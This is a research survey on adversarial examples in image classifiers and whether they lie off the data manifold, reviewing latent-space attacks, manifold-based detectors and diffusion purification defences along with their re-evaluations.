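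The design favours nearest neighbours because the training points on the two sheets are directly opposite each other, which puts the nearest-neighbour boundary exactly on the decision axis. With 450 training points, the test points are at distance 1 from the nearest training points, at the edge of the balls. A weak attack during training probably contributed as well. Near the sheets, the loss gradients of the trained networks were almost zero, which hindered the version of PGD used in training. Simpler attacks that ignore the gradient's length did better.

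Whether errors exist near the data is therefore a different question from whether a given attack can find them. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, builds a general theory on this distinction. The theory assigns each point of the manifold an escape energy, the size of the smallest perturbation that moves it to the decision boundary. The share of data with an escape energy of at most δ measures how much vulnerability exists. A separate part of the theory describes whether an attack can reach the boundary with the information available along its path. The theory is structural and doesn't include an algorithm for computing that share for a real network.

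On MNIST, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell made adversarial examples for networks and tested a nearest-neighbour classifier on them. It did about as well as the network of Mądry and colleagues up to an L-infinity size of 0.3. At 0.5, it still had 78 percent accuracy while the network had none, because examples aimed at the network often failed to transfer. No classifier can be robust at that size, since an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier did fool it, though the altered digits began to look like the digits it mistook them for. The network's labels for these images did not change, and it classified one as a 0 that most people would probably read as an 8.

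In a follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) replaced the balls in adversarial training with Voronoi cells. A training perturbation could be any length as long as it didn't bring the image closer to a training image of another class than to the original. On MNIST, this gave 76.3 percent accuracy against perturbations of size 0.4, compared with 2.6 percent for the network of Mądry and colleagues, which had trained only on perturbations up to 0.3. The tests used just two gradient attacks, so stronger ones might lower the figure. On CIFAR-10, both methods averaged 29 percent accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes.

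### Splitting the risk by direction

Zhang and colleagues, whose example of a boundary with narrow dips showed that slanted perturbations can succeed where perpendicular ones fail, also proved a general bound:

adversarial risk(ε) ≤ standard risk + normal risk(ε) + in-manifold risk(2ε) + nearby-normal risk(ε).

The standard risk is the ordinary error rate. The normal risk is the share of images that can be misclassified after a perturbation of length up to ε perpendicular to the manifold. The in-manifold risk is the share of images that have a misclassified image within 2ε of them on the manifold. The nearby-normal risk is the share of images that count towards neither the normal nor the in-manifold risk, but have a neighbour within 2ε on the manifold that can be misclassified after a perpendicular perturbation.

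The proof of the bound starts with an adversarial example within ε of an image and the point on the manifold nearest to that example. This manifold point is within ε of the adversarial example, so it is within 2ε of the image. If the classifier gets the manifold point wrong, the image counts towards the in-manifold risk. If the classifier gets it right, a perpendicular step from it leads to an error, which the normal or nearby-normal risk covers. The manifold must be smooth and bounded, and ε must be small enough that every point in the tube has only one nearest manifold point. The classifier's score must also be continuous, and its decision boundary must have no thickness.

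If the normal risk is zero, the nearby-normal risk disappears from the bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest training against perpendicular perturbations alone. But every point in the tube lies in a perpendicular direction from its nearest manifold point, so a normal risk of zero requires the classifier to be right on almost the whole tube. The example with the dips shows that a normal risk close to zero isn't enough.

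Zhang and colleagues checked the bound on circles in a plane and flat sheets in three dimensions, all with a gap of 1. The bound held but was loose. For a circle divided into two classes, the measured risk at ε = 0.1 was 7 percent and the bound was 17 percent. For a circle divided into four arcs with alternating labels, the measured risk at ε = 0.25 was 31 percent and the bound was 100 percent.

### Separate classes and sparse photographs

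Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's guarantees require separate classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether four image collections meet this condition. In CIFAR-10, the smallest L-infinity distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220, about seven times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. In MNIST it was 0.812, compared with a typical attack size of 0.1. The classes were separate in all four collections, apart from a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images. Yang and colleagues proved that when classes are separate, assigning every point to the nearest class is both accurate and robust. They blamed current training methods for failing to achieve both.

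The measurement is limited evidence that the manifolds are far apart. L-infinity distance depends only on the value that differs most, and two unrelated photographs almost always differ greatly in at least one value. The manifolds could also come much closer together than the sampled photographs do.

Even if the classes are separate, the nearest-neighbour guarantee needs dense data. The smallest distance Yang and colleagues found between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes was 0.212, which implies a reach of at most 0.106. For ε = 8/255, every natural image would then need a training image of its class within 0.15, or 38 brightness steps, in every pixel value. Real collections are much too sparse for this. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that a nearest-neighbour classifier using L-infinity distance had an error rate of 21 percent on MNIST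 and 82 percent on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 90 percent. One classifier's failure on sparse data can't establish their inference that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is inherent in the images, because Yang and colleagues' proof uses distances to the whole class rather than to a sample of it.

The distance between classes doesn't determine how robust a trained network is, either. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares altered versions of MNIST that have the same distance between classes. Robust accuracy was 91.3 percent on a smoothed version and 94.6 and 98.6 percent on two others.

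Adversarial training also works better than the count of balls suggests. On the parallel sheets, widening the gap from 10 to 500 cuts the share of the tube that the balls can cover by a factor of about 40, but in the 2019 experiments, accuracy averaged over perturbation sizes fell only from 94 to 87 percent. A new photograph almost never lies within 8/255 of a training photograph in every pixel value, so the ball model guarantees nothing about it. Yet the most robust CIFAR-10 network classifies 75 percent of test photographs correctly under attack.

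Networks evidently extend correct labels well beyond the balls, and a suitably designed network can do this without extra data. For example, if d is 30, doubling the width and height of CIFAR-10 images by repeating pixels multiplies the number of balls needed by about a billion, but a classifier that averages the repeated pixels needs no more training images than before.

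## Experiments that keep attacks on the manifold

If networks fail mainly because training does not constrain their labels off the manifold, attacks confined to the manifold should rarely succeed. Researchers test this by perturbing the input of an image generator instead of the pixels.

### Attacking the latent code

A generator G turns a list of numbers z, the latent code, into an image G(z). The images it can produce stand in for the data manifold. The attack first finds a code that reproduces a given image as closely as possible. It then searches for a change ζ to the code that maximises

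loss( f(G(z + ζ)), y ), with the size of ζ at most η,

where f is the classifier and y the correct label. PGD works here as it does on pixels, because the chain rule turns the gradient with respect to the pixels into a gradient with respect to the code. The generator then decodes the altered code into an image.

One can safely assume that a cat is still a cat after an attack that changes each pixel by at most 8/255, but even a limited change to the latent code can turn a 5 into a 6. Stutz and colleagues therefore count an image as an on-manifold adversarial example only if its original label is still the most probable one under the true distribution of the data. Nobody knows that distribution for real images, so they train a separate generator for each class and assume that a generator trained only on 5s produces only 5s.

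The result also depends on what counts as the manifold. *OMG-ATTACK* (2023) defines the manifold of a class as all images that a perfect classifier would assign to it. An ordinary adversarial example of a cat still looks like a cat, so it is also on the manifold under this definition, and there is no longer a distinction between ordinary and on-manifold attacks.

### Letters, digits and clothing

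Stutz and colleagues used three real datasets: EMNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CelebA faces. Their generators for these had latent codes of only ten numbers. They also made a synthetic dataset, FONTS, by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. Once the font and letter are fixed, six numbers determine each image, so the manifold is known exactly. They also trained generators on FONTS to compare a learned manifold with the true one.

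Ordinary adversarial examples for the letters left the manifold almost at right angles. For the digits, Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold near each image by the flat space through the image and its 50 nearest neighbours. An adversarial example's distance from this space was about equal to the length of the perturbation. But almost any perturbation would give this result, because in an image of 784 pixels, a random perturbation has on average 94 percent of its squared length outside a given 50-dimensional space, and 99 percent outside a six-dimensional one.

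Training gives a stronger reason to expect right angles. If training has brought the loss close to zero everywhere on the manifold around an image, the loss doesn't change in any tangent direction. The gradient then has no tangent component, and an attack that follows it leaves the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold, but these were significantly harder to obtain. These attacks changed recognisable features, for instance by removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Most of the face examples did not look realistic because the generators were not good enough.

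To see how such errors relate to test accuracy, Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, the networks made fewer test errors and latent attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed. The pattern held for several network designs and for attacks with an L2 limit, though it was weaker for clothing images, where the generators were less accurate. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are test errors, meaning images that could occur in ordinary use and that the classifier gets wrong.

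The link can be weaker when the manifold has many dimensions. On the 500-dimensional spheres, even a network with no observed test errors had on-manifold errors near typical points. On a manifold of six or ten dimensions, errors must be fairly common to lie close to most images.

Training on latent attacks made the letter classifiers more accurate on new images, especially when they had few training images, but did not protect them against pixel attacks. Ordinary adversarial training did protect against pixel attacks, but it needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images as normal training to reach the same accuracy. When Stutz and colleagues used a single generator for all classes, some attacks changed the true label, and training on the resulting images slightly reduced accuracy.

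### Natural photographs

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) report a less reassuring result in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, where on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than ordinary ones. They attacked the latent codes of generators that take the class as an extra input. All but one of their ImageNet figures match those in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (Lin, Lau and colleagues, 2020), so the two papers are not independent evidence on this point. Lin and colleagues took photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes and replaced each with the closest picture that their generator, StyleGAN, could produce, so all their images lie exactly on the generator's manifold.

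The table gives accuracy in percent. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 rows come from Xiao and colleagues and the ImageNet rows from Lin and colleagues.

| Images | Training | No attack | Pixel attack (PGD) | Latent attack (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.82 | 3.92 | 10.74 |
| | Against pixel attacks | 98.73 | 95.51 | 15.53 |
| | Against latent attacks | 98.63 | 2.11 | 96.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.80 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
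| | Against pixel attacks | 80.72 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| | Against latent attacks | 78.93 | 3.21 | 26.66 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| | Against pixel attacks | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| | Against latent attacks | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 |

Against networks with ordinary training, the latent attack was stronger than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10, and only by two percentage points. It was much stronger against networks trained to resist pixel attacks, but the sizes of the two attacks are not comparable. Xiao and colleagues chose the latent limits (1 for MNIST, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet) based on the quality of the generated images, and they acknowledge that the resulting pixel changes can be large. A network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 per pixel value may have faced much larger ones.

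The table also shows that neither kind of training protects against the other attack. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a model in which the data are normally distributed, with variance λ in a given direction. They calculate that training against perturbations of limited pixel length has the same effect as multiplying this variance by

1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ)),

where L is larger for weaker attacks. The factor is 2.6 if Lλ is 1 but only 1.02 if Lλ is 100, so this training prepares the classifier mainly for directions in which the images hardly vary. A change to the latent code moves an image farther in directions in which images vary more. For latent attacks on data that lie exactly in a flat subspace, L replaces Lλ in the formula, and the factor is the same in every direction the generator covers. Adversarial images for real networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fitted this picture. Training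 against pixel attacks increased their variance in the directions of least variance, and training against latent attacks increased it in the directions of greatest variance.

Xiao and colleagues also compared attacks of equal pixel length that were restricted to the directions in which images of a class vary most or least. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network's accuracy was 12 percent under attacks restricted to the 500 directions of greatest variance and 22 percent under attacks restricted to the 500 of least variance. For an adversarially trained network and sets of 1,000 directions, they report accuracies of 58.74 and 66.43 percent but contradict themselves about which accuracy goes with which set.

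However, a flat space of 500 dimensions approximates the data manifold poorly. Neighbour-based estimates of d for CIFAR-10 are mostly below 35, so most of those 500 directions leave the manifold at any given image. Two other experiments approximated the manifold separately around each image, and their results suggest the opposite. Shamir and colleagues found that attacks kept off their local approximation succeeded with much smaller perturbations than attacks kept on it. In *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024), the loss on adversarial CIFAR-10 images tended to fall as more of the perturbation lay along the manifold.

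Xiao and colleagues agree with Stutz and colleagues that on-manifold adversarial examples exist and that ordinary adversarial training does little against them, but they disagree about how serious these errors are. Stutz and colleagues say they are hard to find and become rarer as test accuracy improves, whereas Xiao and colleagues describe a powerful attack that current defences neglect. A fall in accuracy from 91.80 to 3.41 percent on CIFAR-10 looks too large for ordinary test errors.

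An imperfect generator probably accounts for part of it. If the generator produced realistic photographs, training on its output should improve accuracy on unaltered images, as it did for the letters. Lin and colleagues also saw accuracy rise from 74.72 to 78.10 percent on test images that their generator could reproduce exactly. But on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 91.80 to 78.93 percent, which suggests that the attacked images differed from real photographs in ways that affected the network.

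### Curves with exact labels

Kindermans and Staats avoided both imperfect generators and uncertain labels by drawing images from a formula. Each image shows a curve, and the classifier has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. The curve is a sum of 300 waves,

position(t) = Σ (aᵢ, bᵢ) · sin(ωᵢt + φᵢ), for t from −2 to 2,

and the values of a, b, ω and φ make up a latent code of 1,200 numbers. A program computes 100 points along the curve, checks whether the line through them crosses itself, and draws the result in 60 by 60 pixels. Every step except the labelling is differentiable, so PGD can search the latent code directly, and the program can recompute the true label after each attack.

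Each 3,600-pixel image depends only on the positions of the 100 points, which are 200 coordinates, so the intrinsic dimension is at most 200 and the dimension gap is at least 3,400. Encoding the image in 1,200 numbers doesn't by itself make the manifold low-dimensional.

Kindermans and Staats trained ResNet-34, a standard image network, on 66 million images without repeating any, and it reached 98.75 percent accuracy on new curves. The task is not trivial, since the same network trained on about 33,000 images reached only 89.35 percent. They then repeated the main experiments with images of 120 by 120 pixels.

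| Accuracy, percent | 60 by 60 pixels | 120 by 120 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.75 | 99.59 |
| Most effective latent attack | 94.8 | 98.62 |
| Pixel attack of L2 size 0.15, ordinary training | 12.86 | – |
| Pixel attack of L2 size 0.15, training with noise | 92.84 | 96.50 |
| Pixel attack of L2 size 0.30, training with noise | – | 88.52 |

A perturbation of L2 size 0.15 spread over a whole 60-by-60-pixel image changes each pixel by less than one brightness step. Perturbations of this size still fooled the network on most images, while the best latent attack lowered its accuracy by only four percentage points.

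The most effective latent attack had an L2 size of 0.075, which isn't directly comparable to the pixel attack's 0.15, but the drawing rule allows a rough conversion. Moving a 100-pixel stretch of curve sideways by about a seventieth of a pixel changes the image by an L2 size of 0.15. A latent change of 0.075 can move part of a typical curve by more than a pixel. The latent attack could therefore change the pixels much more than the pixel attack did, yet it caused far fewer errors.

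A weak search may explain some of the difference. Accuracy was lowest at a latent size of 0.075 and rose again for larger attacks, although a larger limit also permits every smaller change. PGD searches for changes that raise the loss for the original label. Adding or removing a crossing can do this, but the network's new answer is then correct. A search that avoided such changes might find more errors, so 94.8 percent is only an upper bound on the network's accuracy under on-manifold attacks. The choice of search method also mattered in *ATLAS-AL* (2026), where several methods searched the latent code of the same generator but differed in how many errors they found and how widely those errors were spread.

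The errors also differed in how close they were to the true boundary between the classes. Kindermans and Staats estimated the distance from each image's code to the nearest code with the opposite true label. About 6 percent of all images were within 0.01875 of such a code, compared with 53 percent of the images that the network misclassified without any attack. In these images, it was hard to see whether the curves crossed. Errors from latent attacks were also closer to the true boundary than typical images. Pixel attacks fooled the network on both easy and difficult curves.

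Kindermans and Staats then trained a network on images with random noise of standard deviation 0.08 added to every pixel. The noise has a typical L2 length of 4.8, 32 times the length of the attack, so training now covered the space around the manifold. The error rate under the pixel attack fell from 87 to 7 percent. They attribute the prevented errors, 92 percent of the original total, to off-manifold changes. Training with noise could also make a network less sensitive to changes along the manifold, so the improvement doesn't prove this. But when they split the remaining successful perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, most of the strength still came from the off-manifold parts, even though the perturbations now concentrated on meaningful parts of the curve.

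With the larger images, the dimension gap rises to at least 14,200. The network became more robust to latent attacks and, with ordinary training, more vulnerable to pixel attacks. Noise training helped again, but accuracy at 120 by 120 pixels was 88.52 percent under attacks of L2 size 0.30, compared with 92.84 percent at the smaller image size under attacks of size 0.15, which make the same change per pixel. The pixel attack results are what one would expect if the extra directions cause the errors. The network may have resisted latent attacks better simply because crossings are easier to see in a sharper picture, since accuracy without an attack rose as well.

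This is the cleanest evidence that a network can be right almost everywhere on a manifold and wrong very close to it. It is uncertain how far the result applies to photographs. Kindermans and Staats had about 55 times as many images as the ImageNet training set, all correctly labeled, and they note that noise training worked much less well when other researchers tried it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

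### Rendered objects

On-manifold errors are much more common when the network is less accurate. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) trained networks on about half a million computer-generated pictures of objects in 11 categories. Ten numbers describe the camera and eleven describe each of up to four lights, so the images of each object lie on an exactly known manifold of at most 54 dimensions. Starting from a correctly classified picture, they searched within the range of camera settings used in training for a small change that caused an error. The object stays the same, so its label does too. Their search doesn't use gradients, but tries many variations and continues from the most promising ones.

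| Network | Test accuracy, percent | Pictures with an error found nearby, percent | Average camera change, percent of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82 | 45 | 2.32 |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80 | 53 | 2.22 |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76 | 58 | 1.79 |
| ResNet18 | 75 | 71 | 1.83 |
| DeiT, distilled | 64 | 86 | 1.22 |
| DeiT | 63 | 85 | 1.27 |
| ViT | 58 | 85 | 1.34 |

Madan and colleagues take these errors as evidence against theories that adversarial vulnerability comes from differences between training images and adversarial images. But the more accurate networks, in the upper half of the table, also have fewer errors nearby, which fits Stutz and colleagues' claim that on-manifold errors are test errors. A network that misclassifies a quarter of new pictures is bound to have many errors close to pictures it gets right. The curve classifier, which misclassified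 about one image in 80, had far fewer.

In a simpler experiment, Madan and colleagues measured how much data it takes to remove such errors. They drew points from two separate cubes and trained networks until they classified more than 99 percent of new points correctly. With too little data, the search still found an error inside the correct cube near almost every point. Robustness took almost a hundred times as many training points in 100 dimensions as in 20, and in 500 dimensions even 10 million points were not enough. The cubes have the same dimension as the space around them, so there is no dimension gap, and the difficulty comes from the intrinsic dimension alone. Even with enough data, networks were not always robust. In 20 dimensions, retraining a robust network from new random starting weights raised the share of points with an error nearby to 99 percent.

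### Attacks with diffusion models

Diffusion models produce far more realistic photographs than the generators Stutz and colleagues used, which should make them better approximations of the manifold. An attacker can add a classifier's gradient at each step of noise removal, so that the finished picture shows one class but the classifier assigns it to another. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) tested this guidance with Stable Diffusion on ImageNet classifiers. The pictures fooled the ResNet-50 network that guided them 99.6 percent of the time when the wrong class was chosen at random.

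Collins and colleagues compared pictures generated with and without the classifier's gradient and found them nearly identical, differing only by an ordinary small perturbation. They suggest that the diffusion model pulls the picture towards natural images while the classifier pushes it towards the nearest region with the wrong label, and that the process settles on adversarial examples just beside the manifold. If so, the high success rate reflects the same off-manifold errors that pixel attacks exploit, and it supports Xiao and colleagues less strongly than it appears to.

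Their method, NatADiff, is designed to prevent this. It averages the classifier's response over rotated, cropped and other altered copies of the picture, which weakens small perturbations. It also steers the diffusion model with a text prompt that names both the true and the wrong class. With randomly chosen wrong classes, the pictures fooled ResNet-50 in 96.9 percent of cases. They also fooled a different network, Inception-v3, in 60.1 percent of cases, compared with 35.0 percent for plain guidance and 11.8 percent for PGD. Adversarial training offered little protection against these pictures.

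These errors are less likely to depend on tiny perturbations, but the pictures' labels are less certain. A picture generated from the prompt "banana and burger" may contain some of each, and the success rate counts every answer other than the intended class as an error. Collins and colleagues also found that visible flaws in some pictures inflated the success rate against their largest network. Exact labels, like those in the experiment with curves, would show how many of these pictures the classifiers got wrong and how many had changed class.

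Other attacks start from a real photograph and change it through a generative model. In the same comparison, the diffusion-based attacks DiffAttack and ACA fooled ResNet-50 on 92.5 and 78.8 percent of images, compared with 99.4 percent for PGD. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes a search through the latent codes of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses and restores images, with a soft limit on the change per pixel. The perturbations it finds are mostly smooth and spread over large areas. But the search isn't limited to codes that natural photographs would have, so the decoded image can still lie off the manifold.

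Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argue that the images a generator can produce often include no adversarial example within a small pixel distance of the original. Their attack therefore decodes the photograph's code before and after altering it, and adds the difference between the two decoded images to the photograph. This avoids the generator's reconstruction errors and allows changes in up to twice as many dimensions as the code has numbers. The changes can stay small because the result doesn't have to lie on the manifold, and it generally falls outside the set of images the generator can produce.

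## Detectors and defences that rely on the data manifold

If adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, a defender should be able to recognise them by their position, or move them back onto it before classifying them. Researchers have tried both, and their results are also evidence about whether adversarial examples do lie off the manifold.

### Detecting adversarial inputs by their local dimension

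*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) estimated the intrinsic dimension around individual images. A normal image's neighbours lie mostly on one manifold, so the estimate should be close to that manifold's dimension. An adversarial example lies just off the manifold, and its neighbours probably come from several manifolds that together span more dimensions. Ma and colleagues therefore expected a higher estimate for adversarial examples.

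They looked for the difference in a network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from an image. They took a batch of 100 normal images and made 100 adversarial versions and 100 versions with random noise of the same size. They fed all 300 to the network and, at every layer, measured the distances from each image to the nearest 20 or 30 normal images in the batch. They then used the maximum likelihood estimator to estimate a dimension from these distances. For the CIFAR-10 network, each image had 26 estimates, one per layer, counting the input as a layer. Finally, they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on these estimates to separate the adversarial images from the normal and noisy ones.

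Ma and colleagues scored the detector by the probability that it rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50 percent. Against five attacks, the detector scored between 82.4 and 99.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and between 92.2 and 99.8 percent on MNIST. It beat, in every comparison, detectors based on the density of nearby training images and on the network's uncertainty. When trained only on the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, it still scored between 82.3 and 93.3 percent against the other four attacks on CIFAR-10.

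These scores are weaker evidence about the manifold than they seem. On CIFAR-10, the estimates separated adversarial images from the others only in the last few layers, not at the input or in the convolutional layers. The difference was largest at the final output, which consists of ten class probabilities. A higher dimension there reflects how the network responds to an image rather than where the image lies among photographs.

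A simple calculation shows why the estimate from pixels hardly changes. Suppose the data fill a flat d-dimensional sheet and an image lies at height h above it. The number of data points within distance r of the image is proportional to (r² − h²)^(d/2). The local dimension is the rate at which this number grows with r, in relative terms, which gives

local dimension at distance r = d · r² / (r² − h²).

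The result is above d, as Ma and colleagues expected, but by only 3 percent if the neighbours are at distance 10 and the perturbation has length 1.74.

### What re-evaluation found

Ma and colleagues also tested the detector against an attack designed to evade it, and the attack failed on at least 95.7 percent of images. But Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reduced the accuracy of the protected CIFAR-10 network to 5 percent with changes of about 8/255. The attacker didn't need to know about the detector, because the detector missed adversarial examples that the network misclassified with high confidence. Ma and colleagues had used each attack's default settings, which produce low-confidence examples for their strongest attack.

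Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, asked whether better training could fix the detector. They trained and tested it on the same attack and confidence level, which favours the detector. On CIFAR-10, it caught 89 percent of low-confidence examples from a standard attack, but only 40 to 65 percent at higher confidence levels. It caught only 43 percent of low-confidence examples from an attack that also penalises the sum of all pixel changes. Training on five confidence levels at once gave worse results, with detection rates below 45 percent for every attack.

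On CIFAR-10, the detector caught fewer than a quarter of the adversarial examples made for a different network, but most of these didn't fool the target network anyway, so there was often nothing to detect. The failure was clearer on MNIST, where some high-confidence examples fooled the target network more than 98 percent of the time and the detector caught only 31 percent of them. The detector had probably learned the traces of particular attacks rather than a property that all adversarial examples share.

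### Moving images back to a learned manifold

PixelDefend (Song et al., 2018) uses a generative model to estimate how probable an image is. It searches near the input for a more probable image and passes that to the classifier. Song et al. reported 46 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network with ordinary training. An attack by Athalye et al. reduced this to 9 percent. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

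Defense-GAN, which Samangouei and colleagues published in the same year, replaces the input with a similar image that a generator can produce. For MNIST, Athalye and colleagues found images within the generator's range that were very close to the original digits but were misclassified. A perfect projection onto that range would leave these images unchanged and give no protection. In practice, the search for a similar image was imperfect and accidentally undid some of the perturbations, so the attack on the complete defence succeeded only 45 percent of the time.

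Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one conference, including these two and the detector of Ma and colleagues. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they deprived attacks of useful gradients without removing the classifier's errors. The researchers overcame six of the seven completely and Defense-GAN partially. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their accuracy below the reported levels.

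These failures are consistent with the off-manifold account. A generator may produce images that would never occur in nature, so the manifold it learns can differ from the true one. An adversarial example can then lie on the learned manifold but off the true one, and projecting onto the learned manifold won't remove it. The classifier may also make errors on the true manifold, which no projection can fix. The attack on Defense-GAN doesn't show which of these problems it exploited.

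A detector is itself a classifier trained on a limited set of images, so an attacker can look for inputs that fool both the detector and the network. If classifiers fail in directions that their training data don't cover, detectors are likely to fail there too.

A theorem by Fawzi and colleagues implies that perfect projection, which labels each image by the nearest generated one, would make their ordinary CIFAR-10 network at least about fifteen times as robust. But perturbations with a norm less than 1 percent of a typical image's would still fool it on a quarter of generated images.

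In the curve-drawing experiment of Kindermans and Staats, attacks on the manifold caused few errors, which suggests that projecting perturbed images back onto it would remove most of the errors. If perfect projection onto a known manifold instead left a classifier as vulnerable as before, that would count against the off-manifold account.

### Adding noise and removing it again

Later defences replaced these generators with diffusion models. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which needs neither a detector nor a specially trained classifier. DiffPure first shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds random noise. In the main CIFAR-10 setting, the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 brightness steps, five times the largest change the attacker may make. This is enough to mask the perturbation but leaves the main shapes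 recognisable. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps. Each step follows the score towards more probable images and adds a little fresh randomness. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images steadily closer together. Too much noise also erases the object, so an intermediate amount works best. They also proved that the distance between the purified image and the clean one is at most the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the amount of noise. This bound therefore limits the damage that purification can do, but it can't show that purification brings an image closer to the original.

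DiffPure's first results were better than those of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it had a robust accuracy of 70.64 percent, compared with 65.24 percent for the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, it reached between 40.93 and 44.39 percent with three classifiers, compared with between 35.50 and 39.25 percent for adversarial training. DiffPure also doesn't have to be designed for a particular type of attack. In another CIFAR-10 test, a network trained against L-infinity perturbations kept 49.0 percent accuracy under L-infinity attacks but only 19.2 percent under L2 attacks, while DiffPure kept 70.0 and 70.9 percent.

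### Lower figures from stronger tests

An attack on DiffPure needs gradients through the whole denoising process, and Nie and colleagues had computed them with a numerical method that can be inaccurate. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the gradients more directly, and DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 46.84 percent. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83 percent. For GDMP, another diffusion-based defence, Lee and Kim measured 75.59 percent with approximate gradients and 24.06 percent with better ones. DiffPure did much better against L2 perturbations of up to 0.5, with a robust accuracy of 79.45 percent.

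Part of the remaining robustness comes from randomness. Nie and colleagues had seen a hint of this when robust accuracy was 39.86 percent if they removed the noise without adding fresh randomness, compared with 70.64 percent if they added it. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) goes further and concludes that these defences evade attacks through randomness and cannot remove adversarial perturbations.

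Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, separated the two effects by using the same random numbers during the attack and the test. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 71.9 percent under a standard attack with changing random numbers, 59.3 percent when the attack averaged over them, and 23.7 percent when they were fixed. On ImageNet, robust accuracy fell from 63.7 to 29.5 percent.

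A real attacker doesn't know the random numbers in advance, so randomness makes the attack harder. But it would do so even if adversarial examples had nothing to do with the manifold, so the figures with fixed randomness better measure how much the learned manifold contributes. These figures are low, but an undefended network has a robust accuracy of about zero.

### What purification does to a perturbation

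Yuezhang and Wei found that purification moves adversarial images further from the originals, contrary to the common explanation that it restores them. For CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the originals was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after it. Purification also reduced the images' visual similarity to the originals by a standard measure. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise finds that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation, and more often smooth or redirect it.

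Purification helps because it makes perturbed versions of an image more alike. With fixed randomness, it reduced the distance between perturbed versions and their common centre from about 1.00 to 0.24. The centre moves away from the original image, but usually not far enough to change the label. When Yuezhang and Wei used more noise, the average fraction of a small random perturbation's length that remained after purification fell from 0.55 to 0.20, and robust accuracy rose from 0.1 to 35.3 percent.

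They explain the shrinking with normally distributed data. If the data have variance σ² in some direction, a step of size h along the score multiplies a displacement in that direction by

1 − h/σ².

For h = 0.01, a displacement in a direction with variance 1 keeps 99 percent of its length, while one in a direction with variance 0.0125 keeps 20 percent. Images vary little in directions that leave the manifold, so purification mainly shrinks the off-manifold part of a perturbation. Measurements on a real diffusion model fitted this pattern, but the perturbations were random, not adversarial.

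Shrinking mostly the off-manifold part of a perturbation makes a network more robust, which supports the off-manifold account. The remaining errors needn't lie on the manifold. At the setting with 23.7 percent robust accuracy, about 0.23 of a random perturbation's length remains, which would reduce a change of eight brightness steps to about two. From the classifier's sensitivity to perturbations of that reduced size, Yuezhang and Wei predicted a robust accuracy of 26 to 28 percent, close to the measured value. Incomplete shrinking is therefore enough to explain most of the remaining errors.

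### Purification in 2026

Recent purifiers replace the single round of adding and removing noise with a search for a better image. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 66.23 percent across three types of perturbation. But its tests used approximate gradients, so they may overstate its robustness. DiffPure's accuracy was 81.45 percent in a test of this kind, but only 46.84 percent in Lee and Kim's stronger test.

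*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) reports the highest figures. Its method denoises the image at two or three noise levels and repeatedly moves it towards a combination of the results. The high noise levels suppress the perturbation, and the low ones restore detail. In the main CIFAR-10 test at 8/255, which approximated the gradients, the three-level version kept 88.57 percent accuracy. Under a stricter test on 128 images, the two-level version fell from 88.27 to 71.09 percent.

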